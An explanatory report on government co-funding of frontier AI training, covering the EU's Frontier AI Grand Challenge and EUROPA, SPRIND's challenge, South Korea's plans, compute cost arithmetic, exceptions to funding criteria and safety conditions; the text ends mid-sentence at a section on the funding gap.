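# Public co-funding of frontier AI training: approval criteria and exceptions for single projects

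## What governments co-fund, and what an exception to the criteria is

Public co-funding of frontier AI training means that a government covers part of the cost of developing a highly capable AI model, and the developer or its investors cover the rest. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, though the exact threshold varies by programme. The government can contribute money or time on state-owned computers. The European Union, South Korea, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada were running or preparing such programmes in 2025 and 2026.

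Governments choose whom to fund using criteria they publish beforehand. An eligibility criterion is a condition an applicant must meet before assessors score its proposal, such as having a research team in the country. Assessors then rank the eligible proposals by scoring them on award criteria, such as technical ambition. Sometimes a government makes an exception, which means it departs from its criteria for a project it considers exceptional. An exception can take four forms, which differ in who makes the decision and who learns of it.

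### What training a frontier model costs

Developers train a model by running it over very large quantities of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and adjusting its internal settings as they go. This computing power, known in the industry as "compute", is the biggest expense of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Hindustan Times' account of the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. Computing and the infrastructure around it cost Anthropic $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023.

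Not all of this goes to training, because the same chips also run the models for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that at least $5.93 billion of the first-half sum went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, and about $2.4 billion to serving paying customers.

Research spending covers far more than training the models that reach the public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and other research. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up about 23% and 12% of research compute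 spending, though the error bars on these estimates are wide. A government that funds only the final run therefore pays for a small part of what it takes to learn how to do that run well.

The chips also need a building and a power supply. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the up-front cost of a data centre that draws one gigawatt of electricity at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. By Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, staff made up about 15% of MiniMax's expenses and research compute 45% in the first nine months of 2025. At Z.ai, staff made up about 23% and research compute 59% in the first half of that year. A 2024 Epoch AI study of the cost of developing individual models gave staff a larger share, 29–49%, and energy 2–6%.

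A government can contribute to any of these items, and South Korea's plans suggest that chips tend to get the most money. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (Seo, 2026), a Korean report on the science ministry's budget proposal for 2027, lists 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's upcoming Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (word fragments) of high-quality training data. It lists 25 billion won for an AI talent programme, less than a hundredth of the sum for chips.

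### The instruments

A grant is money that the developer does not repay and for which the state takes no ownership. SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, gives grants to ten teams (*TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI*, 2026). Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, also gives grants, but it covers only a share of a business's costs. In its *Frontier AI Discovery* call, it covers up to 70% for a small firm and up to 50% for a large one.

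A government can co-fund training by giving companies free time on its own computers. Sovereign AI, a British government programme that invests in AI companies, offered startups up to a million GPU hours each on national supercomputers, according to its *Offer Beyond Investment*. A million GPU hours is equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year, and would cost $1.5 million to $3 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed for one common Nvidia chip.

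In equity funding, the state buys a stake in the developer and shares in its gains or losses. South Korea has chosen equity for its new frontier project and requires participating companies to match the state's investment with private money. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said the aim is to share any returns with the public (The Korea Times, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

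Off-take is a binding promise to buy a project's output, here computing time, over several years. The builder still has to raise the capital, but having a committed customer makes that easier. The EU has adopted this model for its "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that industry will build and run. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, described the public side as an "anchor customer" and expected more than €20 billion of private investment to follow (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

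Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, decides case by case whether companies must repay money from its *AI Compute Access Fund*. Companies whose projects have large benefits to Canada and manageable risk may keep the money, while a strong proposal with little public benefit may get only a loan. Conditionally repayable funding falls between the two, and ISED can forgive the debt if the company reaches set milestones, such as bringing its product to market.

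| Programme | Public sum | Instrument | What it funds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI gigafactories | Varies by project; most of it due from the next long-term EU budget | Off-take | Computing time from up to seven gigafactories | EuroHPC JU |
| Germany: Next Frontier AI Challenge | €125 million | Grant in three stages | Research by ten teams, up to €26.5 million each | SPRIND |
| South Korea: frontier AI project | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) planned | Equity, with matching | Chips and training data for one concentrated effort | The Korea Times |
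| South Korea: national foundation model project | 1,000 GPUs for each of two finalists through 2027 | Computing time | Korean general-purpose models | The Korea Times |
| UK: Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million GPU hours per startup; up to £100 million in contracts | Computing time, procurement, equity | AI startups, datasets, visa costs of foreign staff | Sovereign AI |
| UK: Frontier AI Discovery | At least £2.5 million, then at least £50 million planned | Grant | Feasibility studies, then demonstrators | Innovate UK |
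| Canada: AI Compute Access Fund | Up to C$300 million | Grant or loan | Half to two-thirds of smaller firms' cloud computing costs | ISED |

Japan's GENIAC scheme, India's IndiaAI Mission and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource also subsidise computing or provide computing time. All three began in 2024, and the American pilot mainly serves researchers and teachers.

Few of these programmes could pay for a frontier model in the strict sense. The Canadian fund supports projects with computing costs of at most C$5 million, and the British feasibility studies cost between £25,000 and £50,000 each. Of the programmes in the table, only the EU's and the new South Korean project operate on a scale roughly comparable to the industry's.

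### Why governments pay, and whether it is enough

Governments most often argue that co-funding reduces dependence on other countries. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has said that the country needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations (The Korea Times, *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model*, 2026). The ministry also cites national security. EuroHPC JU cites "strategic autonomy" and also aims to give researchers, public bodies and small companies access to computing power that they could not easily afford.

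The main doubt is whether these programmes are large enough. Anthropic spends about $108 million a day on compute at its third-quarter rate. South Korea's planned $3.5 billion would cover about a month of that spending, or two months if private investors matched it in full, and the German programme's €125 million would cover little more than a day. In Europe, officials expect at least €20 billion of private investment across up to seven gigafactories. At the price Epoch AI gives, €20 billion would not build even one data centre of one gigawatt.

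A comparison by chip count gives a similar result. Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would supply the same capacity. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million. If each of South Korea's 10,000 new chips counted as ten H100s, the country's project would have about 6% of OpenAI's total, which will have grown by the time the project starts.

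These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the governments. Anthropic's bill includes serving customers, and a state-backed project does not have to repeat every experiment the leaders have already run. Ryu's stated target, a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source ones, is also below the very top. MiniMax spent about $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai about $216 million, so South Korea's budget is at least sixteen times what either of them spent. But the companies' figures are from 2024 and 2025, and costs have risen steeply since. It is also unclear whether followers need less experimentation. Denain and Wu examined the spending of three companies and found the evidence inconclusive.

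SPRIND requires its teams to promise at least a tenfold improvement on some essential measure, such as data efficiency or energy use, using a different method from the large laboratories. The agency is betting that frontier progress will come from less expensive methods. Even so, it calls its €125 million "a launchpad, not the endgame", and plans to help three winners raise up to €1 billion each afterwards.

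The South Korean government seems to have accepted the doubt about size, at least in part. Ryu said companies in the country's existing model competition had told the ministry that they could not reach the frontier by competing for modest shares of GPUs, and that someone would have to pool the resources. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026). A separate fund of state and private money is to invest more than 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors in 2027 (The Korea Herald, *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors*, 2026), though that covers much besides model training.

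A shortage of money can lead a government to make an exception. If it can afford only one serious attempt, it has a reason to concentrate on the project it believes in most, and published criteria can make that harder because they treat all applicants alike.

### The life of a funding decision

Most decisions go through the same stages, whatever the instrument. The agency first publishes a call, a document that sets out the money available, the purpose, the criteria and the deadline. Officials then check eligibility. In Canada, companies submit a short statement of interest, officials respond within five business days, and only companies that pass may submit a full application. Innovate UK also checks whether a proposal fits the subject of the call, and sends only those that do to assessors.

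Assessors score the remaining proposals, but the scores alone do not decide which ones are funded. Innovate UK warns applicants that it may be unable to fund a high-scoring project, and says it wants a portfolio, meaning a spread across technologies, markets and types of organisation. ISED weighs regional representation, diversity of ownership and risk in a similar way. An agency that passes over a higher-scoring bid on such grounds is not making an exception, because it told every applicant in advance that it might do so. Still, a vague enough portfolio clause gives officials much of the freedom of an exception without requiring them to call it one.

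The award is a contract that sets which costs the state will cover and when it will pay. It may contain a clawback, a term that lets the state recover its money if the recipient breaks the conditions. During the work, the agency checks progress against milestones. The Canadian fund does this through regular meetings as the company claims its costs. Far more depends on the reviews at SPRIND. All ten teams receive up to €3 million, up to six of them then receive €8 million more, and up to three receive another €15.5 million. If every place is filled, the payments add up to €124.5 million, nearly the whole budget, and more than three-quarters of that goes out after the first review.

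The evaluation at the end of a project covers whether it delivered what the contract promised, and ISED requires a final summary report from the company for this. The evaluation also covers additionality, the part of the result that would not have happened without the public money, which is harder to assess. Auditors from outside the agency may later, sometimes years later, examine whether the agency followed its own rules and spent the money well. Because they were not present when officials made the choice, they rely on the call, the scores and whatever reasons the officials wrote down.

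### Four kinds of exception

To illustrate the differences, suppose a ministry offers €200 million to a developer of a national AI model, on condition that the developer has raised the same amount from private investors by the closing date. A company called Alder has an unusually promising design but has raised only €120 million.

A *waiver* is a decision to release one named project from a criterion that applies to it. When the minister allows Alder's application to go forward with €120 million, the minister knows exactly who will benefit, and Alder has probably asked for the waiver. Competitors find out only if the ministry publishes the decision. Another company with €120 million may not have applied because it believed the rule.

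An *exemption* is a rule, written in advance, that excuses a whole class of projects from a criterion. Here the call states that companies less than three years old need no private money. Alder is two years old, so it qualifies, as does any other company that young. Officials make this decision before they see any bids, and anyone can read it. How much of a safeguard this provides depends on how many companies fit the description. If officials know that Alder is the only young AI developer in the country, the exemption is in effect a waiver for Alder.

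In a *direct award*, the ministry gives the funding to a chosen recipient without an open competition. It signs a contract with Alder on the ground that no other company could do the work. The ministry may well be right, but no competitor has had the chance to show otherwise, and most will hear of the contract when the minister announces it. Without rival bids, nobody can later compare Alder's offer with what else the money might have bought.

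A *rule change* alters a criterion for all applicants, sometimes while a competition is running. For example, two weeks before the closing date, the ministry publicly lowers the required private contribution from €200 million to €100 million. A company that gave up in the spring because it could not find €200 million cannot put together a bid in two weeks. Unless the ministry also extends the deadline, the change helps the companies that were still competing, and perhaps only Alder.

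The same €120 million company gets its chance in all four cases, and the outcome may look identical on the day of the award. The cases differ in whether a competitor could have had the same chance and whether it could have known about it.

Some calls allow for later changes, and applicants know this from the start. Innovate UK, for example, reserves the right to adjust the funding for its competitions "under exceptional circumstances", such as changes in government policy. This provision covers the amount of money, not the criteria.

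A government can also keep its existing rules and open a second programme with different ones, as South Korea has done. Its existing competition continues, while the ministry plans to choose a lead developer for the frontier project through a separate tender, possibly as early as February 2027, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. No one formally receives an exception, but the companies still in the older competition entered it when it was the government's main effort. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reported that it was unclear how the government would divide the work between the two.

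## Defining a frontier project and its entry conditions, including safety

Officials assessing bids for frontier AI projects cannot measure whether a model will be "at or near the highest capability of its time" before it exists. Funders therefore rely on substitutes: the size of the planned model, the computing needed to train it, the scores it should reach, or the novelty of the method. The choice of substitute largely determines who can apply, and in the EU it also affects which safety rules the winner has to follow.

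### Four ways to define "frontier"

The simplest substitute is the number of parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for free supercomputer time that ran from February to June 2026, asked for at least 400 billion. Anyone can check the count once a model is public. But a large model trained on too little data can be worse than a smaller one trained on plenty, and the count is easy to raise. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, most parameters sit in separate blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Adding blocks increases the total and takes up memory, but it hardly increases the computing per token. A company short of computing could therefore reach 400 billion parameters with blocks that add very little to what the model can do.

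Parameter thresholds also go out of date quickly. An earlier EU competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge of November 2023, required 30 billion parameters, so the minimum rose thirteenfold in 27 months. Even so, the new minimum was smaller than models already released. Meta had released one with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and the French company Mistral released one with 675 billion in December 2025, two months before the EU's call. Developers can also treat a minimum as a target. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company that was among the winners of the earlier competition, delivered a model with about the required 30 billion parameters.

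Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, reflects both model size and the amount of data. It is harder to inflate because every operation uses chip time. Lawmakers tend to prefer it. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and a 2025 California law sets one at 10^26. But the figure in a funding bid is a forecast, which officials can confirm only after the run and only from the developer's own records.

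A company avoiding regulation wants to stay below a compute threshold, and may do so by training a small model on text that a much larger one has written, so that most of the computing went into the larger model. A company seeking a subsidy has the opposite incentive, and can exceed the threshold by running the same data through the model more often than is useful. The threshold also becomes outdated as better methods reach the same capability with fewer operations.

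Scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, come closest to what governments want. The European Commission hoped for a model that would outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks, and South Korea's vice minister Ryu wants one that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. But developers can train on the test questions, or choose tests and rival models that favor their own. Domyn, the Milan company that later won the Grand Challenge, compared its larger model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*. Both American models date from 2024.

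A call that uses benchmarks must also set a date for the comparison. A model that beats the best system of February 2026 may be well behind by the time its developer finishes it in 2027. If the target moves with the field instead, the developer can do everything it promised and still fail because a rival did better.

Funders who ask for novelty give up on matching the scale of the leading laboratories. Innovate UK wants its Frontier AI Discovery projects to produce capabilities that are new to the world. The advance must come from the model's architecture, the training method or the core learning algorithm, so an applicant cannot qualify just by buying more chips. Small teams can enter such a competition, but assessors have to judge proposals by what they promise. They may also be unable to tell whether an idea is new, since the leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

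### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission and EuroHPC JU opened the Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 and gave applicants two months to bid. They offered a single prize: up to 2.5% of the capacity of all EuroHPC supercomputers for one year. The Italian computing centre Cineca, in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), summarised the entry conditions:

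- The model must have at least 400 billion parameters and a modular design, such as mixture-of-experts.
- Applicants must be established in the EU and under EU control. (The gigafactory tender has control rules of its own.)
- A private company must lead, though academic partners may join.
- Applicants must have developed models with more than 100 billion parameters and have expertise in all official EU languages.
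- The winner must publish the model's weights (the trained parameters) and its architecture, and comply with the AI Act.

The size condition is ambiguous. Cineca gives a minimum of 400 billion parameters, but the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), which announced the call, specifies "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters". Parameters do not measure computational capacity, so it is unclear what would count as equivalent. A company planning a modular model of 300 billion parameters, with 100 billion active on every token, could argue that its model does more computing per token than a 400-billion-parameter model with only 40 billion active. It is uncertain whether officials would have accepted this argument, but the ambiguity lets them admit a bid they like without granting a waiver.

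The experience condition probably excluded the most applicants. Europe's research consortia have so far worked at a much smaller scale. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build transparent models for European languages, has trained models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, and the German consortium Soofi has trained one of 30 billion. None of these models would have met the condition, but Domyn's did. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists models of 263 and 355 billion parameters among Domyn's earlier work, so the minimum for the new model was only about 13% above the largest model Domyn had already built. The condition lowers the risk of paying for a team's failed first attempt at large-scale training, but it also limits the prize to companies that had already found the money to train large models without it.

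It is fair to ask whether Domyn is under EU control. *AI firm Domyn bets on regulated industries to chase $1 trillion future* (Sergie, 2026) described the company as backed by G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, and reported that G42 and Nvidia are its partners in a planned $10 billion supercomputer project. An outside investor does not necessarily control a company, and nothing suggests that Domyn failed the control test. But the Commission did not explain in its announcement how it had checked.

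#### The earlier competition

The Large AI Grand Challenge of 2023–24 had almost the opposite entry rules. According to AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge*, only single small or medium-sized firms established in the EU could apply, which excluded consortia, large companies and universities. Up to four winners would each receive €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours. They had to train their models from scratch, according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge*. South Korea's competition has the same rule.

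The organisers then exceeded their own limit of four prizes. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* describes how EuroHPC JU found additional computing time on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona, and the organisers gave 800,000 hours of it, with funding, to Multiverse Computing, the Spanish company in fifth place. In the terms of the previous section, this was a rule change after the deadline, and it benefited one company. The change was fairly harmless, because the assessors had ranked the bids before anyone knew there would be a fifth prize, and officials did not get to choose who received it.

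#### How the Commission chose EUROPA

The Commission had planned to publish the result in May 2026 and did so on 19 June. It chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn that also includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) justifies the choice on the grounds that the project should strengthen Europe's capacity to develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure, which would be true of any eligible bid. The announcement does not include scores, the number of bids or the assessors' names. Trabucchi's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, an article in the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, called the choice a geopolitical decision as well as a technological one.

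The organisers were more open two years earlier, when they reported that 94 companies had applied and that Multiverse had come fifth. For the 2026 competition, outsiders cannot tell whether Domyn beat a dozen strong rivals or had none. This lack of information matters more when there is only one prize. *Sovereign Compute*, by aicentral, points out that the EU has no fallback if EUROPA does not deliver.

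Expert advice also came late. The Commission set up a forum of senior experts to consider how its wider Frontier AI Initiative could best achieve its aims, but the forum was due to first meet on 23 April 2026, ten days after the deadline for bids, according to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*.

#### Progress since June

By the end of October, the consortium was planning to release a model of about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). On 20 October, Domyn released Domyn Edge, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, which it had trained on EuroHPC's Leonardo supercomputer. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told reporters that Europe has the technical resources it needs but must invest more and persuade its companies to use European systems.

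The experience of earlier winners suggests that a 2027 release is realistic but leaves little time for delays. Tilde won in June 2024, got access to its supercomputer in September, began training in March 2025 and released its model that September. That took fifteen months for a model less than a tenth the size of EUROPA's. On the same timetable, EUROPA would release its model in September 2027.

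### What the prize can train

Domyn called the prize one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever granted (Domyn, 2026). A rough calculation shows how far it goes. The number of operations needed to train a model is approximately

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each active parameter takes part in per token during training. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct the error. All the parameters are active in a conventional, "dense" model, but in a mixture-of-experts model only those in the selected blocks and in the parts that every token passes through are active.

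Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Training a model of the same total size but with only 40 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24, a tenth as many. Both would meet the 400-billion-parameter minimum, but the dense model would fail the call's condition of a modular design.

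| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Multiple of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 billion | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 400 billion | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 0.36 |
| EUROPA's planned 500 billion, if a tenth is active | 50 billion | 15 trillion (assumed) | 4.5 × 10^24 | 0.45 |
| Soofi S, upper limit | at most 30 billion | 27 trillion | at most 4.9 × 10^24 | at most 0.49 |
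| Domyn Edge, if dense | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.03 |

Converting the prize into operations requires the number and speed of EuroHPC's chips. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*, a slide presentation, lists 30,324 graphics chips in service and another 27,104 due in three new machines, JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius. JUPITER opened in September 2025, and the other two entered the ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC JU still describes France's Alice Recoque, which will be as powerful as JUPITER, as a future system. Without it, the total is 57,428 chips, and 2.5% of them is about 1,440.

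Many of these chips are old. The 27,104 new ones are Nvidia GH200s, each with an H100-generation processor, and the encyclopedia article *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* lists 4,480 H100s in MareNostrum 5. Most of the remaining 26,000 or so are AMD MI250X and Nvidia A100 chips, which are about a third as fast as an H100 at this kind of work. The whole network is therefore equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, and the prize to about 1,000.

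JUPITER's 24,000 chips can perform 40 × 10^18 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to slides from a workshop at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. In the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that many developers use for training, they would run at about half that speed, or 8.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. Large training runs often achieve about 40% of the theoretical maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At that rate, a thousand chips would perform about 10^25 operations in a year (31.5 million seconds). The total could be a quarter lower if the consortium achieves only 30%, or up to twice as high if it trains in 8-bit arithmetic.

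So the full prize provides about 10^25 operations, and the last column of the table also shows roughly what share of it each model would use. A dense model of 400 billion parameters would need more than three and a half years of the prize's compute. With one year's compute, a developer could train it on only about 4 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model would need a little over a third of the prize. Requiring a modular design therefore also kept the project within the compute the prize could provide.

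Even the cheaper model leaves less computing for experiments than developers usually want. Its training run would use 36% of the total, compared with Denain and Wu's estimates of 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The prize of a thousand H100-equivalents is also small by industry standards, at about 0.06% of what Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. At the hourly chip prices Denain and Wu assumed, a company could rent the same capacity for $13 million to $26 million.

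Domyn may not have to rely on the prize. Stanciuc reports that the company raised about $1.1 billion in August 2026, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand Colosseum, its own supercomputer in southern Italy, with close to 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. These chips are considerably faster than H100s, but even at H100 speed they would give Colosseum nearly six times the capacity of the prize. That makes EUROPA more likely to succeed, but it also makes it harder to argue that the model would not exist without the EU's contribution. The consortium may value the official endorsement at least as much as the computing time, particularly since Domyn sells to governments and banks.

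### SPRIND's search for new methods

SPRIND's Next Frontier AI Challenge, by contrast, set no minimum size and excluded incremental improvements to existing designs. *The Vision* (2026) invited new architectures, training methods and types of data, as well as systems of many cooperating AI agents. Jano Costard, who heads the agency's challenges, argued that anyone who copies what the leading laboratories did five years ago will end up five years behind (SPRIND).

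The entry conditions are also looser on nationality. Teams from anywhere in Europe could apply, including countries outside the EU, and four of the ten that SPRIND selected in July 2026 are British or Swiss. The selected teams' projects include AI for robots, systems that keep learning after their initial training, and the automation of scientific discovery. One team is training a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text. Few of the teams would have met the Grand Challenge's condition of experience with models above 100 billion parameters.

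The Commission chose one project, EUROPA, so the outcome depends on whether that project produces a competitive model. SPRIND spreads its €125 million over three stages and two years. No team can receive more than €3 million before the first stage ends in February 2027, so early mistakes cost relatively little. If seven of the ten ideas fail in the first two stages, the agency can still end up with three companies, and it will have learned something about the failures.

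The weak point is the novelty test, which requires teams to promise a tenfold improvement on an essential measure. SPRIND's examples include energy consumption and the ability to learn continuously. A jury can later check whether a system uses a tenth of the energy for the same task, but continuous learning has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what a tenfold improvement in it would be. A team can also choose the measure on which it looks best and get worse on others, so a method that needs a tenth of the data but fifty times the computing would pass.

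SPRIND relies on its jury to notice such things. According to SPRIND's website for the initiative, the jury looks for breakthrough potential "rather than cataloguing weaknesses". This makes sense when most bids will fail and a few might succeed spectacularly, because a jury that marks down every weakness tends to select safe proposals. This approach also gives rejected applicants little to dispute.

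SPRIND has published more about its selection than the Commission has. It named all ten jurors, who include professors, company founders and SAP's chief technology officer. One of them, Johannes Otterbach, is an adviser at SPRIND and helped start the challenge, so the agency has a voice in a jury that otherwise comes largely from outside. The agency's pages differ on how much power the jury has. The initiative's website states that the jury selects the teams, while SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* states that it assists SPRIND in selecting them. The difference would matter if the agency wanted to keep a team that the jury had voted out.

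SPRIND names eight of the ten recipients and describes the other two as being in "stealth mode", a term for startups that keep their work secret. Competitors and journalists cannot check whether an unnamed team met the conditions, though there may be good commercial reasons for the secrecy.

### Safety and openness conditions

The only safety requirement in the announced conditions of the Grand Challenge is that the winner must comply fully with the AI Act. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a summary by a business association, also lists a commitment to "European values", which is too vague to test. The more detailed rules were in a guide for applicants.

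The AI Act's requirements depend on the size of the training run. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattacks. Developers of models below this threshold mainly have to provide documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. They are exempt from most of the documentation if they release the model under an open licence.

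By the arithmetic above, a dense model with 400 billion parameters would be well above the systemic-risk threshold and subject to the full set of safety duties, but the call does not allow dense models. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size, with a tenth of its parameters active, would stay below the threshold unless its developer trained it on more than 40 trillion tokens. The Commission described modular designs as efficient, and nothing suggests it had another reason for requiring one. But as a result, the EU's flagship frontier project, which is supposed to outperform the best existing systems, might not count as a systemic-risk model under EU law.

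EUROPA could still end up above the threshold, because the count covers all the computing that contributes to the model's abilities, including later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. About two months on Colosseum would add 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model capable enough. Still, the consortium can influence which rules apply through ordinary design choices. The Commission could have avoided this by writing the safety duties into the call.

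*Testing before release.* The AI Act requires evaluation of models above the threshold. The announced terms of the Grand Challenge add no test for models below it. According to SPRIND's website, the jury reviews technical milestones, operational progress, scaling potential and unspecified "other dimensions". Neither SPRIND's announcement of the call nor its challenge page mentions a safety condition. Any such condition would be in the agreement that the teams sign.

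*Security of weights.* Whoever has a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards. Companies that sell access to closed models have strong reasons to guard the weights. EUROPA has to publish its weights, so theft is a concern only until the release. Likewise, developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for systemic-risk models must protect the weights until they publish or delete them.

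A *published safety framework* is a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The code of practice calls for one, again only for models above the threshold, while the announced terms of the two competitions don't include this condition.

The openness condition has become stricter. Winners of the 2023–24 competition could either release their models for non-commercial use or only publish their findings, according to LUMI, the Finnish supercomputing centre. EUROPA does not have that choice. Its condition is still weaker than what some researchers mean by open. OpenEuroLLM, for example, also promises to publish its data and its training and testing code. SPRIND's announced terms do not require an open release, which fits its aim of creating companies that can raise a billion euros each.

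Openness helps safety by letting independent researchers examine the model. But if someone discovers a dangerous ability after the release, EUROPA's developers will have no way to recall the copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict access.

### Should funding depend on safety conditions?

A funder has an advantage over a regulator because it can set terms before training starts, when plans are still easy to change. It can also require more than the law does, since nobody has to apply. The case for setting such terms is particularly strong for projects like EUROPA, where the public provides the computers, the state requires an irreversible release, and the ordinary legal duties may not apply. A condition in the call would close that gap without new legislation. It would also treat all bidders alike, whatever the size of their planned training runs.

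Critics can object that this would cause delay. EUROPA has its computing time for one year, so it could lose about 8 × 10^23 operations for every month it waits for approval, more than twice what Domyn Edge needed in total. Tilde already lost nine months between winning and starting to train, while the industry's costs and capabilities were rising steeply. This is a good argument against a long approval procedure before training, but a much weaker one against a test before release, when the training is over and the computers are free for other work.

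Another objection is that safety conditions duplicate regulation, since a company might have to satisfy the AI Act's supervisors with one set of tests and the funding agency with another. aicentral notes that EUROPA already has obligations that private developers lack, including its 24 languages and the open release, and each extra duty makes public money less attractive to the strongest companies. A funder can avoid most of the duplication by using the existing rules. For example, the Commission could have required the winner to meet the AI Act's systemic-risk duties regardless of the size of its training run.

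Critics can also argue that publicly funded laboratories are too weak to need safety conditions. If better open models are already available, a mediocre European one gives criminals nothing new, and a team with €3 million should not spend its time looking for dangers its system cannot pose. This seems right for SPRIND's first stage. It is less convincing for the Grand Challenge, because the Commission cannot easily promise a model at the forefront of global AI and also treat it as too weak to be dangerous. SPRIND also hopes that its teams will surpass today's best systems with new methods, whose risks existing tests may miss. Its stages allow a simple compromise, with no safety conditions for €3 million and serious ones before a team receives €15.5 million.

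Neither competition's announced terms include a clause that lets officials set safety aside for urgency or national security. A funding agency could not waive the EU's AI Act, since it applies whoever pays for the model. But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The 2023 competition avoided this issue by accepting only civil projects, according to AI4Europe. The Commission did not repeat that restriction when it announced the 2026 call, and Domyn has defence contractors as customers. An open, general-purpose model such as EUROPA would not qualify for the exemption, but a system that a government funded solely for its armed forces would. The funding contract might then contain the only safety conditions on that system.

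## Setting the public share and the public return

Once a project has qualified, the funder must decide how much of its cost to pay. The simple way is to fix a percentage, such as half of the computing bill. The EU's gigafactory tender, for example, caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the capital cost. With a set percentage, applicants know in advance roughly what they will get, and officials mostly have to check invoices. The alternative is to work out how much money the project lacks and pay no more than that. This is harder because it depends on forecasts and on guessing what the company would have done without help.

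### Additionality and the funding gap

If a developer would have trained the same model at the same time with its investors' money, a grant has no additionality and only transfers public money to the shareholders. More often the effect is partial, and public money may make a model larger, bring it out a year earlier, or lead the developer to do something unprofitable. EUROPA might well have built some large model without the EU's prize, but it is less clear that it would have built one that covered 24 languages and published the weights.

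Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so officials look at evidence from before the award, such as the business plan the company showed its board or letters from investors who turned it down. Some entry conditions make it harder to establish that a company needs the grant. Canada's ISED asks applicants for computing contracts or invoices that are already in place or in progress, and for revenue or a first large round of venture capital. These show that a company is serious, but they also suggest that it might manage without the grant.

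The funding gap puts a number on the missing money:

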